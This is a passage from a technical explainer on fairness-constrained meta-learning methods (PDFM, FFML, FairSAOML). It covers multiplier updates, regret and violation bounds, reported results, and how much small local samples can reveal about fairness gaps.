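| μ after the first update | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
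| Gap at the new μ | 0 | 4 |
| g | −2 | 2 |
| μ after the second update | 3 − 1 = 2 | 6 + 1 = 7 |

If the updates continue, the multipliers approach 1 and 8, the penalty weights that the counties need, and both gaps approach 2 points. The final multiplier is the rate at which the loss increases as the limit tightens. In county B, tightening the limit by 0.01 points increases the loss by about 0.08.

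For each μ, the *dual function* q(μ) is the lowest value that L can take. It cannot exceed the loss of the best model that meets the constraint, because for such a model the term μg is zero or negative. In county B, q(μ) = 8μ − ½μ², which peaks at 32 when μ = 8. The loss at a gap of 2 points is also 32, so the *duality gap*, the difference between these values, is zero. The multiplier update climbs the dual function because g at the best weight is the dual function's slope. Where the slope jumps, g is still a *subgradient*, a generalised slope.

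A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0. Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalty weight. A finer search might have found a suitable penalty weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

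### How PDFM learns the multiplier

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues brought the multiplier update into meta-learning with Primal-Dual Fair Meta-learning (PDFM), which learns a shared starting multiplier μ along with the shared starting weights θ. "Primal" refers to the weights and "dual" to the multiplier. PDFM constrains the size of the decision boundary covariance to be at most c, so it controls the fairness gap only indirectly.

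Each task t starts from the shared pair and goes through ten rounds on its support set. A round consists of a gradient step on the weights, an average over the weights so far, and a multiplier update that uses this average:

$$\theta_t^{k} = \theta_t^{k-1} - \alpha \nabla\big[f_t(\theta_t^{k-1}) + \mu_t^{k-1} g_t(\theta_t^{k-1})\big]$$

$$\bar\theta_t^{k} = \frac{\theta_t^{0} + \theta_t^{1} + \dots + \theta_t^{k-1}}{k}, \qquad \mu_t^{k} = \max\big(0,\; \mu_t^{k-1} + \eta\, g_t(\bar\theta_t^{k})\big)$$

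Both step sizes are 0.01. Without averaging, the weights can swing between too unfair and too cautious as the multiplier changes. As printed, the algorithm uses the average only to update the multiplier and returns the last weights.

The outer loop follows an idea from economics, in which a central planner announces a price and collects everyone's response. Training sends μ to a batch of eight tasks, lets each one adapt, and measures its loss and constraint on the query set. It then changes θ to reduce the sum of f + μg over the batch and updates the shared multiplier:

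$$\mu \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \mu + \eta \sum_t g_t(\theta_t')\Big)$$

After 4,000 such updates, a new county receives θ and μ and runs the same ten rounds on its own cases. The county doesn't have to choose γ, but someone still has to choose c, and Zhao and colleagues don't give the value they used.

With these step sizes, a county can change its own multiplier only slightly. The covariances reported for the adapted models are at most 0.05, and ten updates at a violation of 0.05 raise the multiplier by only 0.005. In the outer loop, the same violation in all eight tasks raises the shared multiplier by 0.004 per update, which adds up to 16 over training. With these settings, PDFM mostly learns one multiplier for all tasks. That saves the grid search but doesn't do much for tasks that need different weights.

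The sum in the outer update causes another problem, because slack in one task can offset a violation in another. Zhao and colleagues wanted every task to meet its own constraint, but constrained only the sum to simplify the optimisation. After the first update in the table above, county A has g = −2 and county B has g = 2. These sum to zero, so the shared multiplier would not change, even though county B's gap is twice the limit. In a batch of eight tasks, if seven had a covariance of zero, the eighth could reach 8c. When tasks arrive in sequence, as in *Fairness-Aware Online Meta-learning* (2021), constraints summed over time allow similar offsets.

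A new county also uses the same few examples to adjust both its weights and its multiplier. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) warn in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* that a constraint met on the training data may fail on new data. They recommend updating the multipliers on separate data, as PDFM's outer loop does with the query sets. But splitting a support set of ten would leave very few examples for either the weights or the multiplier. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) reports that even on the full Adult dataset, the split made models meet a demographic-parity limit only slightly more often, while their error rates varied more.

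### What the convergence analysis assumes

Zhao and colleagues' analysis of PDFM assumes that the loss and the constraint are both *convex*, meaning that a line segment between any two points on the graph never falls below the graph. It also assumes that the weights stay within a bounded region and that at least one choice of weights satisfies the constraint strictly, with g < 0 (the *Slater condition*).

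The averaging scheme comes from Nedić and Ozdaglar (2007), who use the Slater condition in *Approximate Primal Solutions and Rate Analysis in Dual Subgradient Methods* to bound how far the averaged weights violate the constraint. A short calculation shows why such a bound is possible. Suppose each multiplier update uses g at the current weights. It raises μ by at least ηg, so adding up k updates gives

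$$g(\text{average weights}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i g(\theta^i) \;\le\; \frac{\mu^k - \mu^0}{\eta k}$$

The first step requires convexity. The Slater condition keeps the multiplier from growing without limit, so the bound on the violation shrinks towards zero as k increases. But PDFM runs only ten rounds with η = 0.01, so ηk = 0.1. If the multiplier can rise by 1, the bound is 10, which is useless for covariances of 0.05. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take 10,000 rounds. A larger η would help, but it makes the loss less accurate. *Rate analysis of inexact dual first order methods* (2013) puts both errors in Nedić and Ozdaglar's scheme at order 1/√k, so reducing them tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

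PDFM's proof that the averaged weights converge has gaps even in the convex case. It bounds the distance between the averages after k and k′ rounds by 2M(k′ − k)/(k + 1), where M limits the size of the weights. This bound is small only if k′ is close to k. At k′ = 2k it is nearly 2M, so the averages could still oscillate indefinitely. The assumptions also conflict, because one sets the lowest possible value of g to zero, while the Slater condition requires g to be negative somewhere.

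Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not convex, but point out that gradient descent often works well on them anyway. Averaging weights is riskier. In a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the weight pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both return the input unchanged, but their average, (0, 0), always returns zero.

Without convexity, there may also be no multiplier that gives the right model. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x = 0.52, where the loss is 0.87. But for any multiplier μ below 1, the Lagrangian is lowest at x = π/2, which violates the constraint. For any μ above 1, it is lowest at x = 0, which is stricter than necessary. The dual function peaks at 0.5, so the duality gap is 0.37. Ordinary multiplier updates never converge in this example,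 but a damped version found the solution for every value of ε that Ramirez and colleagues tested.

*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) explains that without convexity, the best multiplier may guarantee only that the constraint holds on average over several models, but a county needs a single model. Flexible networks reduce the problem. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove a bound that depends on the range of functions the model can represent, how hard the constraints are to satisfy and the number of samples. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) also finds that a rich class of models can control the duality gap. Both results still depend on having enough data, which a county with ten cases lacks.

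Multipliers can be unstable in practice too. In *AL-CoLe*, Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) trained networks on COMPAS with the constraint that changing a person's race or sex should hardly change the prediction. The multipliers oscillated under ordinary updates. An *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a squared penalty term, smoothed them and produced a model that was slightly more accurate and met the constraints better.

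In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) found no algorithm with convergence guarantees for their general problem, but they found constrained methods less sensitive to their settings than a fixed penalty was to its weight. In their test on income data for 17,917 people in Oklahoma, ordinary training left a demographic-parity gap of about 20 percentage points between white and non-white residents. Two augmented Lagrangian methods, which limited the difference in loss between the groups, reduced the gap to about 17 and 12 points, but raised the error rate from 20.9% to 22.3% and 24.4%, respectively.

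Guarantees for meta-learning with constraints exist in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. In *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024) bound the average constraint violation across tasks, and the bound is tighter when the tasks are similar. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) prove safety on the new task itself in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*. These results concern safety limits on a system's actions and don't carry over directly to fairness gaps estimated from a few people's labelled data. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) avoids multipliers and instead aims to guarantee group fairness through network layers that solve an optimisation problem.

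### PDFM's results

Zhao and colleagues tested PDFM on held-out tasks from Adult, Communities and Crime, and Bank Marketing. Each cell below gives accuracy and then the demographic-parity gap, averaged over ten runs. K is the number of examples per class. "Masked MAML" is MAML without the sensitive attribute as an input, and Fair-MAML uses its demographic-parity penalty.

| | MAML | Masked MAML | Fair-MAML | PDFM |
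|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 5 shots | 82.1% / 0.227 | 79.9% / 0.157 | 82.8% / 0.159 | 78.2% / 0.026 |
| Adult, 10 shots | 81.9% / 0.211 | 80.0% / 0.143 | 78.2% / 0.114 | 83.8% / 0.123 |
| Adult, 15 shots | 82.7% / 0.179 | 80.2% / 0.141 | 81.0% / 0.141 | 80.4% / 0.011 |
| Crime, 5 shots | 98.4% / 0.450 | 85.8% / 0.322 | 95.1% / 0.442 | 79.0% / 0.200 |
| Crime, 10 shots | 99.6% / 0.463 | 86.5% / 0.275 | 97.6% / 0.432 | 90.1% / 0.215 |
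| Crime, 15 shots | 99.1% / 0.380 | 86.2% / 0.246 | 94.8% / 0.313 | 80.6% / 0.093 |
| Bank, 5 shots | 61.1% / 0.122 | 57.6% / 0.083 | 59.3% / 0.081 | 55.9% / 0.026 |
| Bank, 10 shots | 59.7% / 0.089 | 57.7% / 0.059 | 59.3% / 0.058 | 61.3% / 0.027 |
| Bank, 15 shots | 60.4% / 0.068 | 58.1% / 0.049 | 57.9% / 0.046 | 57.0% / 0.010 |

PDFM has the smallest gap in every row except Adult with 10 shots, where Fair-MAML's is slightly smaller. On Communities and Crime, PDFM is 10 to 19 points less accurate than MAML. On the other two datasets, it ranges from 5 points less accurate to 2 points more accurate. Masked MAML is probably the closer comparison, since PDFM's formulas also leave the sensitive attribute out of the inputs. Masking alone lowers MAML's gap in all nine rows, and on Communities and Crime it lowers the gap more than Fair-MAML does.

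The Bank Marketing results are weak evidence about fairness. Accuracies of 56% to 61% are not much better than random guessing, and a model that gives everyone the same answer has a gap of zero. The gaps of the other three methods also shrink almost exactly in proportion to 1/√K. At that rate, MAML's gap of 0.122 at 5 shots would fall to 0.086 at 10 shots and 0.070 at 15, close to the reported 0.089 and 0.068. Sampling noise shrinks at the same rate when query sets grow with K, so much of the measured gap may be noise.

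On Adult, PDFM's gap goes from 0.026 to 0.123 and then to 0.011 as the number of examples increases. With 20 shots it is 0.018. More data should not make the gap almost five times larger and then eleven times smaller. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this, because PDFM has its largest gap and its highest accuracy at 10 shots on all three datasets. The covariance, which PDFM limits directly, is also highest there. The 10-shot models seem to balance accuracy and fairness differently, perhaps because of a looser limit c or a different choice of final model. Zhao and colleagues mention selecting models that were *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other model was at least as good on every measure and better on one. Such models can range from accurate but unfair to fair but inaccurate. The figures therefore don't show how PDFM's fairness depends on the number of examples.

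They also don't show that PDFM's advantage comes from learning the multiplier, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test PDFM with a fixed multiplier and everything else unchanged. The closest comparison is with the method from their image study. That method limits the same covariance but uses one multiplier for all tasks, chosen by grid search. On Adult with 5 shots, it had an accuracy of 59.7% and a gap of 0.146. But it applies its limit only in the inner loop, so PDFM's advantage could come from adding the constraint to the outer loop. Zhao and colleagues also varied the multiplier from 0.001 to 1,000 for each method that has one, and PDFM still had the best balance of loss and covariance. This suggests that at least part of its advantage doesn't come from learning the multiplier.

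## What changes when tasks arrive one after another?

Fair-MAML and PDFM train on all their tasks at once. But counties might adopt a risk tool one by one, over several years. In this *online* setting, tasks arrive in a sequence t = 1, 2, …, T. The learner adapts its current shared weights θ_t to task t with a support set and makes predictions for other people in that task. Then it receives their true outcomes and updates the shared weights. It can't correct earlier predictions, so people in the first few tasks are left with predictions from a model that has barely trained.

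### Regret and cumulative violation

Write U_t(θ) for the weights that result from adapting θ to task t, and f_t for the loss on the task's other examples. Some tasks are harder than others, so the total loss alone doesn't show how well the learner did. *Regret* compares it with the best single starting point that anyone could have chosen in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t\big(U_t(\theta_t)\big) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t\big(U_t(\theta)\big)$$

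The fairness counterpart is the *cumulative violation*. With g_t for the fairness gap on task t minus the limit c, it is

$$\text{Violation}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\big(U_t(\theta_t)\big)$$

If regret grows in proportion to the number of tasks, T, the learner stays worse than the comparison model by the same average amount per task. If regret grows like √T, the average shrinks like 1/√T, so it is a tenth as large after 10,000 tasks as after 100. Likewise, the average fairness violation approaches zero only if the total violation grows more slowly than T.

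Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that a learner can't always achieve both when it is compared with a model that has to meet the constraint only in total, as Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) recount in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*. Later work on arbitrarily changing constraints therefore compares the learner with a model that meets the constraint on every task. This standard is easier because a single model that is fair on many different tasks may not be very accurate.

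### FFML, the 2021 method

*Fairness-Aware Online Meta-learning* introduced the first fair meta-learning method for this setting, FFML ("follow the fair meta leader"). It is designed to minimise regret while keeping the growth of the cumulative violation sublinear.

After each new task, FFML trains again on the tasks seen so far, or on a random sample of 32 once there are more than that. It therefore has to store old data, even though it can't change old predictions. Both loops adjust the weights and the multiplier much as in PDFM, but the outer loop averages over the sampled tasks, and its multiplier update has an extra term:

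$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta(\bar g - \delta\eta\mu)\big)$$

Here ḡ is the average violation on the sampled tasks' query sets and δ is a constant. If the weights leave a ball of fixed radius around zero, FFML moves them back to the ball's edge.

The extra term δημ keeps the multiplier from growing too large, but it also weakens the constraint. The multiplier settles at μ = ḡ/(δη), so it is positive only while the average violation ḡ is positive. For Adult, the published settings are δ = 60 and η = 0.1, which make the multiplier a sixth of the average violation. If the groups' average scores differ by 0.3 more than the limit allows, μ is only 0.05. In the theoretical analysis, η shrinks over time, which removes this effect, but the published settings for the experiments include a single η for each dataset.

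#### Bounds and their assumptions

The analysis gives these bounds, up to constant factors:

$$\text{Regret}_T \le O(\log T), \qquad \text{Violation}_T \le O\big(\sqrt{T \log T}\big)$$

It assumes that T is known in advance, that the weights stay in a bounded region, and that the loss and the constraint change smoothly. Both must also be *strongly convex*, meaning they curve upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. FFML's own constraint doesn't meet this condition even for a linear classifier, because it limits the absolute value of the decision boundary covariance, and the graph of an absolute value has straight sides and a sharp corner at zero.

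The proof of the violation bound also has a gap. Write V for the cumulative violation when it is positive. The last steps amount to

$$V^2 \le C\,T\,\big(\log T - \text{Regret}_T\big)$$

for some constant C. Regret can be far below zero, because a learner that breaks the fairness limit may be more accurate than a comparison model that respects it. The proof acknowledges that regret could be as low as −FT, where F is the largest possible difference in loss, but then leaves this term out. With the term included, V² is of order T² and V is of order T. Any learner with a bounded gap satisfies that, so the printed proof doesn't establish that the average violation shrinks.

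#### Results on three shuffled datasets

The FFML experiments presented tasks from Bank Marketing (50 tasks), Adult (41) and Communities and Crime (43) in random order. Shuffling makes early and late tasks alike on average, so these sequences contain no lasting change. The support sets had 100 examples per class, far more than the roughly ten in the earlier few-shot experiments.

The table shows results on the last task of each sequence, after adaptation. Each cell gives the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates (1 is parity), followed by the accuracy. Online MAML doesn't receive the sensitive attribute. GenOLC is one of three methods in the comparison that limit the cumulative violation but don't adapt to each task, and it had the best ratios of the three.

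| | Fixed penalty | Online MAML | GenOLC | FFML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.09 / 52.1% | 0.68 / 53.7% | 0.81 / 56.8% | 0.97 / 52.6% |
| Adult | 0.05 / 51.2% | 0.54 / 67.9% | 0.78 / 47.9% | 0.91 / 61.4% |
| Crime | 0.40 / 51.2% | 0.38 / 48.7% | 0.70 / 49.4% | 0.74 / 59.6% |

FFML has the best ratio on every dataset but misses the 0.8 threshold on Communities and Crime. It also ends with the best fairness in charts of performance after each task. But its accuracy is only 53% to 61%, whereas PDFM reached 79% to 90% on Communities and Crime with far fewer local examples. FFML's accuracy on Bank Marketing is 53%, so its good ratio there is weak evidence of fairness, as is PDFM's small gap on the same data.

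The data preparation may explain the low accuracy. The researchers enlarged each task to at least 2,500 examples by rotating people's features through random angles and keeping the original labels. Rotating someone's age, education and working hours has no clear meaning, unlike rotating a photograph. Communities and Crime has 2,216 real rows, so about 98% of the examples in its 43 enlarged tasks must be rotated copies.

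### Why ordinary regret fails when the environment changes

Suppose a model has one weight θ and doesn't adapt to individual tasks. The loss is ½θ² on the first 50 tasks and ½(θ − 10)² on the next 50. The best fixed weight is 5, with a loss of 12.5 on every task. A learner that always uses 5 has zero regret, even though switching from 0 to 10 after task 50 would have given no loss.

*Strongly adaptive regret* avoids this problem by looking at every run of τ consecutive tasks, comparing the learner with the best fixed model for that run, and taking the worst result. With τ = 50, the learner that always uses 5 now has a regret of 50 × 12.5 = 625. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) brought this measure into fair meta-learning in *Adaptive Fairness-Aware Online Meta-Learning for Changing Environments*. Their version, *FairSAR*, compares losses after adaptation and also limits the cumulative violation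 in the worst run of τ tasks:

$$\max_{s}\; \sum_{t=s}^{s+\tau-1} g_t\big(U_t(\theta_t)\big) \le O(T^\gamma), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

### How FairSAOML combines learners

The FairSAOML algorithm keeps several learners, or *experts*, each assigned to intervals of one length. For 18 tasks, the lengths are 1, 2, 4 and 8. The length-4 intervals cover tasks 1–4, 5–8 and so on. An expert becomes active when one of its intervals begins. At task 5, intervals of length 1, 2 and 4 begin, so three experts are active, while the length-8 expert stays inactive until task 9.

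An active expert copies the shared weights and multiplier, then adjusts both on support data. Its step size is inversely proportional to the square root of its interval length, so experts for longer intervals take smaller steps. A sleeping expert keeps the weights from its last update. The number of experts grows only with the logarithm of T, and 96 tasks need six.

FairSAOML weights the experts by their past performance. For each one, R adds up how much lower its objective (loss plus multiplier times violation) was than the shared model's, and C adds up the absolute sizes of the same differences. The expert's weight is proportional to

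$$w(R, C) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi(R+1, C+1) - \Phi(R-1, C-1)\big], \qquad \Phi(R, C) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\max(0, R)^2}{3C}\right)$$

Suppose two experts both have C = 4, but one has R = 3 and the other has R = 0. Their values of w are 0.67 and 0.03, so the first gets 95% of the total weight. An expert with R below −1 gets no weight. The outer loop then updates the shared weights and multiplier using the weighted average of the experts' losses and violations on query data.

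The intervals are meant to let short-interval experts respond to a change without relying on old data. But every active expert starts from shared parameters that earlier tasks have already shaped. In the experiments, the experts with the longest intervals also received the largest weights, and their share kept growing. Zhao and colleagues credit these experts with the method's ability to adapt. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Towards Fair Disentangled Online Learning for Changing Environments* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), instead counts long intervals as a weakness because they carry over information from past environments.

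The original interval scheme requires T in advance. Zhao, Mi and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement in *Dynamic Environment Responsive Online Meta-Learning with Fairness Awareness* by adding experts as the sequence gets longer. They also tried a separate expert for every possible starting task, but this version needed 96 experts by task 96 and was the slowest.

#### What the bounds mean for short periods

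Under the same assumptions as FFML's, the published bounds for the worst run of τ tasks are

$$\text{regret} \le O\big(\sqrt{\tau \log T}\big), \qquad \text{violation} \le O\big((\tau T \log T)^{1/4}\big)$$

The violation bound guarantees little over short runs of tasks. If its unstated constant were 1, the bound would allow an average violation of 0.15 over a sequence of 96 tasks and 0.96 over a run of eight tasks within it, where 1 is a gap of 100 percentage points. The proof also omits the same negative-regret term that FFML's proof omits. Restoring it here weakens the bound for the whole sequence from about √T to T^{3/4}, which still grows more slowly than T.

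#### Results on changing sequences

The main experiment used records of police stops in New York, with race (Black or not) as the sensitive attribute. Zhao and colleagues divided each borough's records into 32 tasks of about ten days each, then joined the tasks from three boroughs to form each sequence. In one sequence, the records became less fair at each step from Brooklyn to Manhattan to Staten Island. In the other, they became fairer from the Bronx to Queens to Staten Island. Each task's support set had 400 examples per class.

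A third sequence used 100,000 film ratings from MovieLens, with gender as the sensitive attribute. It consisted of three copies of the data, 90 tasks in all, with the sign of every other feature reversed in the middle copy. This change is severe, but it would not happen to real film viewers.

In charts comparing FairSAOML with six other methods, it wasn't always the best in the first environment. By the last few tasks, its ratios for demographic parity and equalized odds were above 0.8, and it was more accurate than most of the others. Online MAML without the sensitive attribute was the most accurate method in the first environment but less fair. FFML and two other fairness methods controlled the gap between groups there, but lost fairness or accuracy when the environment changed. Two methods designed for changing environments continued to adapt to maintain accuracy, but had no fairness constraint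 and didn't control the gap.

The police experiment was unusually favourable to the original interval scheme. The borough changes at tasks 33 and 65, and new intervals of all six lengths (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32) begin at those tasks. Every expert therefore updates at each change, and no interval spans two boroughs. Real changes would rarely line up with the intervals this way. MovieLens is a better test because its changes, at tasks 31 and 61, don't match the longer intervals. The 2024 scheme also starts its longest intervals one task before the borough changes, but it still ended with ratios above 0.8.

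The 2023 follow-up, FairDolce, replaces intervals with a model made up of an encoder that adapts to each environment and a classifier that is meant to stay the same. Its regret bound allows the comparison model to change over time and grows with √(T(1 + P)), where P is the total distance the comparison weights move. If they move by a fixed amount at every task, both P and the bound grow in proportion to T.

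### What a long-run guarantee allows

Here are five counties with a limit of 5 percentage points on the fairness gap:

| County | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 17 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gap minus limit | 12 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Running total | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Running total of violations only | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Average violation per county | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |

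The cumulative violation, as FFML and FairSAOML define it, is zero after five counties, even though the first county's gap was 17 points, more than three times the limit. The low gaps in the other counties don't help the first county's defendants. The total would be the same if the 17-point gap came last.

FairDolce avoids this cancellation by adding up only the positive violations, and its bound on that total is of order √T. Yu and colleagues call this total *hard* constraint violation, and their 2026 algorithm achieves nearly the same rate without the Slater condition. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) presents algorithms designed to keep this total small at every point in the sequence, not only at the end.

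But the average still shrinks just because more counties join, as the last row of the table shows. A total violation of √T would allow 10 of the first 100 counties to exceed the limit by 100 points, and 100 of the first 10,000, so the share of badly treated counties would fall from 10% to 1% even though their number grew.

Limiting the fairness gap on every task would protect each county. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025) proves that a constraint can be met in every round of a convex problem if the learner knows a point that satisfies it with room to spare. Giving everyone the same prediction is such a point for demographic parity. However, the guarantee applies to a constraint that stays the same in every round, and a limit on the fairness gap is a constraint that changes with each new county's data.

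Equal treatment at every step can still add up to unequal treatment overall. In *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) give an example with two equally large groups. Half of group A is truly positive throughout the sequence, while nobody in group B is positive in the first half and everyone is in the second. The learner chooses between a rule that always predicts "negative" and a rule that is wrong slightly more than a quarter of the time for both groups. To keep regret low, it has to use the first rule in the first half and the second rule afterwards. It then misses about 62% of group A's positives but only 25% of group B's, because all of B's positives came after the switch.

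Blum and colleagues prove that no algorithm that ignores group membership can avoid such a gap while keeping average regret close to zero. Using group membership doesn't solve the problem in general either, so combining fair experts can still produce unfair predictions. Their result concerns equalized odds, so it doesn't contradict FairSAOML's bounds, which the experiments apply to demographic parity.

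All of these methods treat the sequence of tasks as given, but decisions can change the population that later tasks draw on. For example, a refused loan can affect someone's future income. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) reviews research on "long-term fairness" in this second sense. That research has found that enforcing fairness in each round can fail to produce it over the whole period, and can even harm the disadvantaged group.

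## How much can a few local examples reveal about unfairness?

Every method described so far adapts a model using a gap, a covariance or a one-sided average that it calculates from labelled examples. A county with ten cases provides very little data for that calculation. Basic probability, applied here to invented counties, gives a first idea of how little so few cases can reveal.

### When a group is missing

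Suppose a county draws ten examples at random, and one group makes up 10% of its population. The chance that none of the ten belongs to that group is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If half of the group's members are positive, they make up 5% of the population, and the chance of drawing none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Without a positive example from the group, the county can't calculate the group's true positive rate. Checking equalized odds also requires a negative example from the group, and only about 15% of such samples contain both.

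Drawing five examples per class, as is usual in 5-shot learning, hardly helps. If the group makes up 10% of each class, the five positive examples include no one from the group 59% of the time. The county needs 29 random examples for a 95% chance of including at least one group member, and 59 for the same chance of including at least one positive member.

An average over an empty group divides by zero, so the penalty is undefined. Fair-MAML's one-sided penalties need only the protected group, but that group is often the smaller one and so more likely to be missing. If the software skips the penalty in such cases, fair fine-tuning becomes ordinary fine-tuning without any warning. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids dividing by zero by adding 2 to each group's count, but this can create a false gap in tiny samples. Suppose a model gives everyone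 a score of 0.5. If all ten examples come from one group, that group's average becomes 5/12 and the empty group's becomes 0, so the measured gap is 42 points. With nine people from one group and one from the other, the gap is 24 points.

Another approach is to adjust a small group's counts of correct and incorrect predictions using the counts of other groups, as Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) do in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*. They found that this smoothing made the estimates more stable and reduced their errors. But if the other counts come from the group used for comparison, smoothing also pulls the measured gap between the two groups towards zero, even if the true gap is large.

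### Noise in the measured gap

A sample that includes both groups can still mislead. Suppose a model accepts 50% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity exactly, and a county checks it on ten people from each group. By chance, it might accept six from one and four from the other. If the true acceptance rate is p in both groups, and the sample has n₀ people from one and n₁ from the other, the standard deviation of the measured difference is

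$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)}$$

For p = 0.5 and ten people per group, this is 0.22. The average size of a bell-shaped error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the fair model shows an average gap of about 0.18, or 18 points. Here is the same calculation for other sample sizes:

| People per group | Average measured gap | Chance of a gap of 20 points or more |
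|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 points | 75% |
| 10 | 18 points | 50% |
| 25 | 11 points | 20% |
| 50 | 8 points | 6% |
| 100 | 6 points | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 2 points | practically zero |

Halving the noise takes four times as many people. Equal opportunity compares only people whose true label is positive, so if half of each group is positive, ten people per group give the noise in the first row.

A large sample from one group can't make up for a small sample from the other. With one person from the smaller group and nine from the other, the fair model's measured gap averages 50 points, because the smaller group's rate can only be 0% or 100%. Adding more people from the larger group doesn't reduce that average. With ten people in the smaller group, increasing the other group from 10 to 1,000 lowers the average gap only from 18 to 13 points.

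A small sample may show a real gap in the wrong direction. Suppose the true acceptance rates for two groups are 55% and 45%. With ten people per group, the group with the lower true rate has the higher measured rate 25% of the time, and the measured rates are equal another 16% of the time. Fine-tuning on such a sample could widen the real gap.

Fairness penalties are usually computed from average predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions, which reduces the noise. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, chance alone produces an average gap of about 10 points with ten people per group, instead of 18, but that is still about twice the 5-point limit in the five-county example.

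Rare outcomes can cause the same problem in much larger datasets. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) reports experiments on predicting occupations such as surgeon and physician. With samples of 10,000 and 20,000 people, the measured gender gap in true positive rates for surgeons was usually negative but sometimes positive. At the smaller size, the model predicted "surgeon" for only 41 people in the test set. The gap in positive prediction rates, which is calculated from everyone and not just the true surgeons, was more stable, and the study recommends it for small datasets. However, using it would change the county's goal from equal opportunity to demographic parity.

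### Why small samples exaggerate unfairness

Errors in the signed difference between groups cancel out over many samples, but researchers usually report the absolute difference, where they can't cancel. A fair model's measured gap is never below zero, so its average is too high. Averaging over more tasks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. With ten people per group, a perfectly fair model tested on 500 tasks would show an average gap of about 18 points.

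Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this upward bias for measures that summarise differences between many groups. They proved it for several common measures and found it in simulations for all six that they examined. For two groups with true rates μ₀ and μ₁, their result for the variance between groups amounts to

$$E\big[(\text{measured gap})^2\big] = (\mu_1-\mu_0)^2 + \sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2$$

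where σ² is the sampling variance of each group's measured rate. They correct for the bias by estimating the last two terms and subtracting them, with zero as the lowest possible result. Suppose a model accepts five of ten people in one group and three of ten in the other. The squared gap is 0.04, but the estimated noise is 0.025 + 0.021 = 0.046, so the corrected gap is zero. If it accepts nine and three, the squared gap is 0.36 and the noise is 0.03, and the corrected gap is 57 points instead of 60.

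The correction works on average over many samples, so the estimate for any one county is still noisy. It also fails for the smallest groups. Lum and colleagues estimate the noise from y(1 − y)/n, where y is the measured rate and n is the number of people in the group. In a group of one, y is either 0 or 1, so the estimated noise is zero, although the true noise is largest at that size.

Researchers often calculate a range of uncertainty for such an estimate with the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the same data with replacement. But each resampling adds more noise. In simulations with 100 groups that were treated equally well, 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance between groups never contained the true value of zero, and neither did intervals for the version corrected once. After Lum and colleagues also subtracted the noise added by the bootstrap, over 99% of the intervals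 contained it. On the Adult dataset, this second correction changed the conclusion. The uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero difference.

### How large a gap can a small sample detect?

A county could test whether a gap is larger than chance would explain. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual fixed threshold, such as 10 or 20 points, with a statistical test that depends on group size. If all four counts (accepted and rejected people, inside and outside the group) are at least 30, the method uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts by treating all combinations of the four underlying shares as equally likely, updates these probabilities with the observed counts, and finds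 the range that contains the true gap with 95% probability. The Bayesian test detects a violation only if this range excludes zero.

Suppose a model accepts six of ten people in one group and three of ten in the other. The measured gap is 30 percentage points, but the 95% range runs from roughly −13 to 60 points, so the true gap could be twice as large or could favour the other group.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated the smallest disparity that their test can detect. For a group of ten, the results are:

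| Share of the whole population that the model rejects | Rejections needed among ten people to detect a disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 |
| 40% | 8 |
| 50% | 9 |

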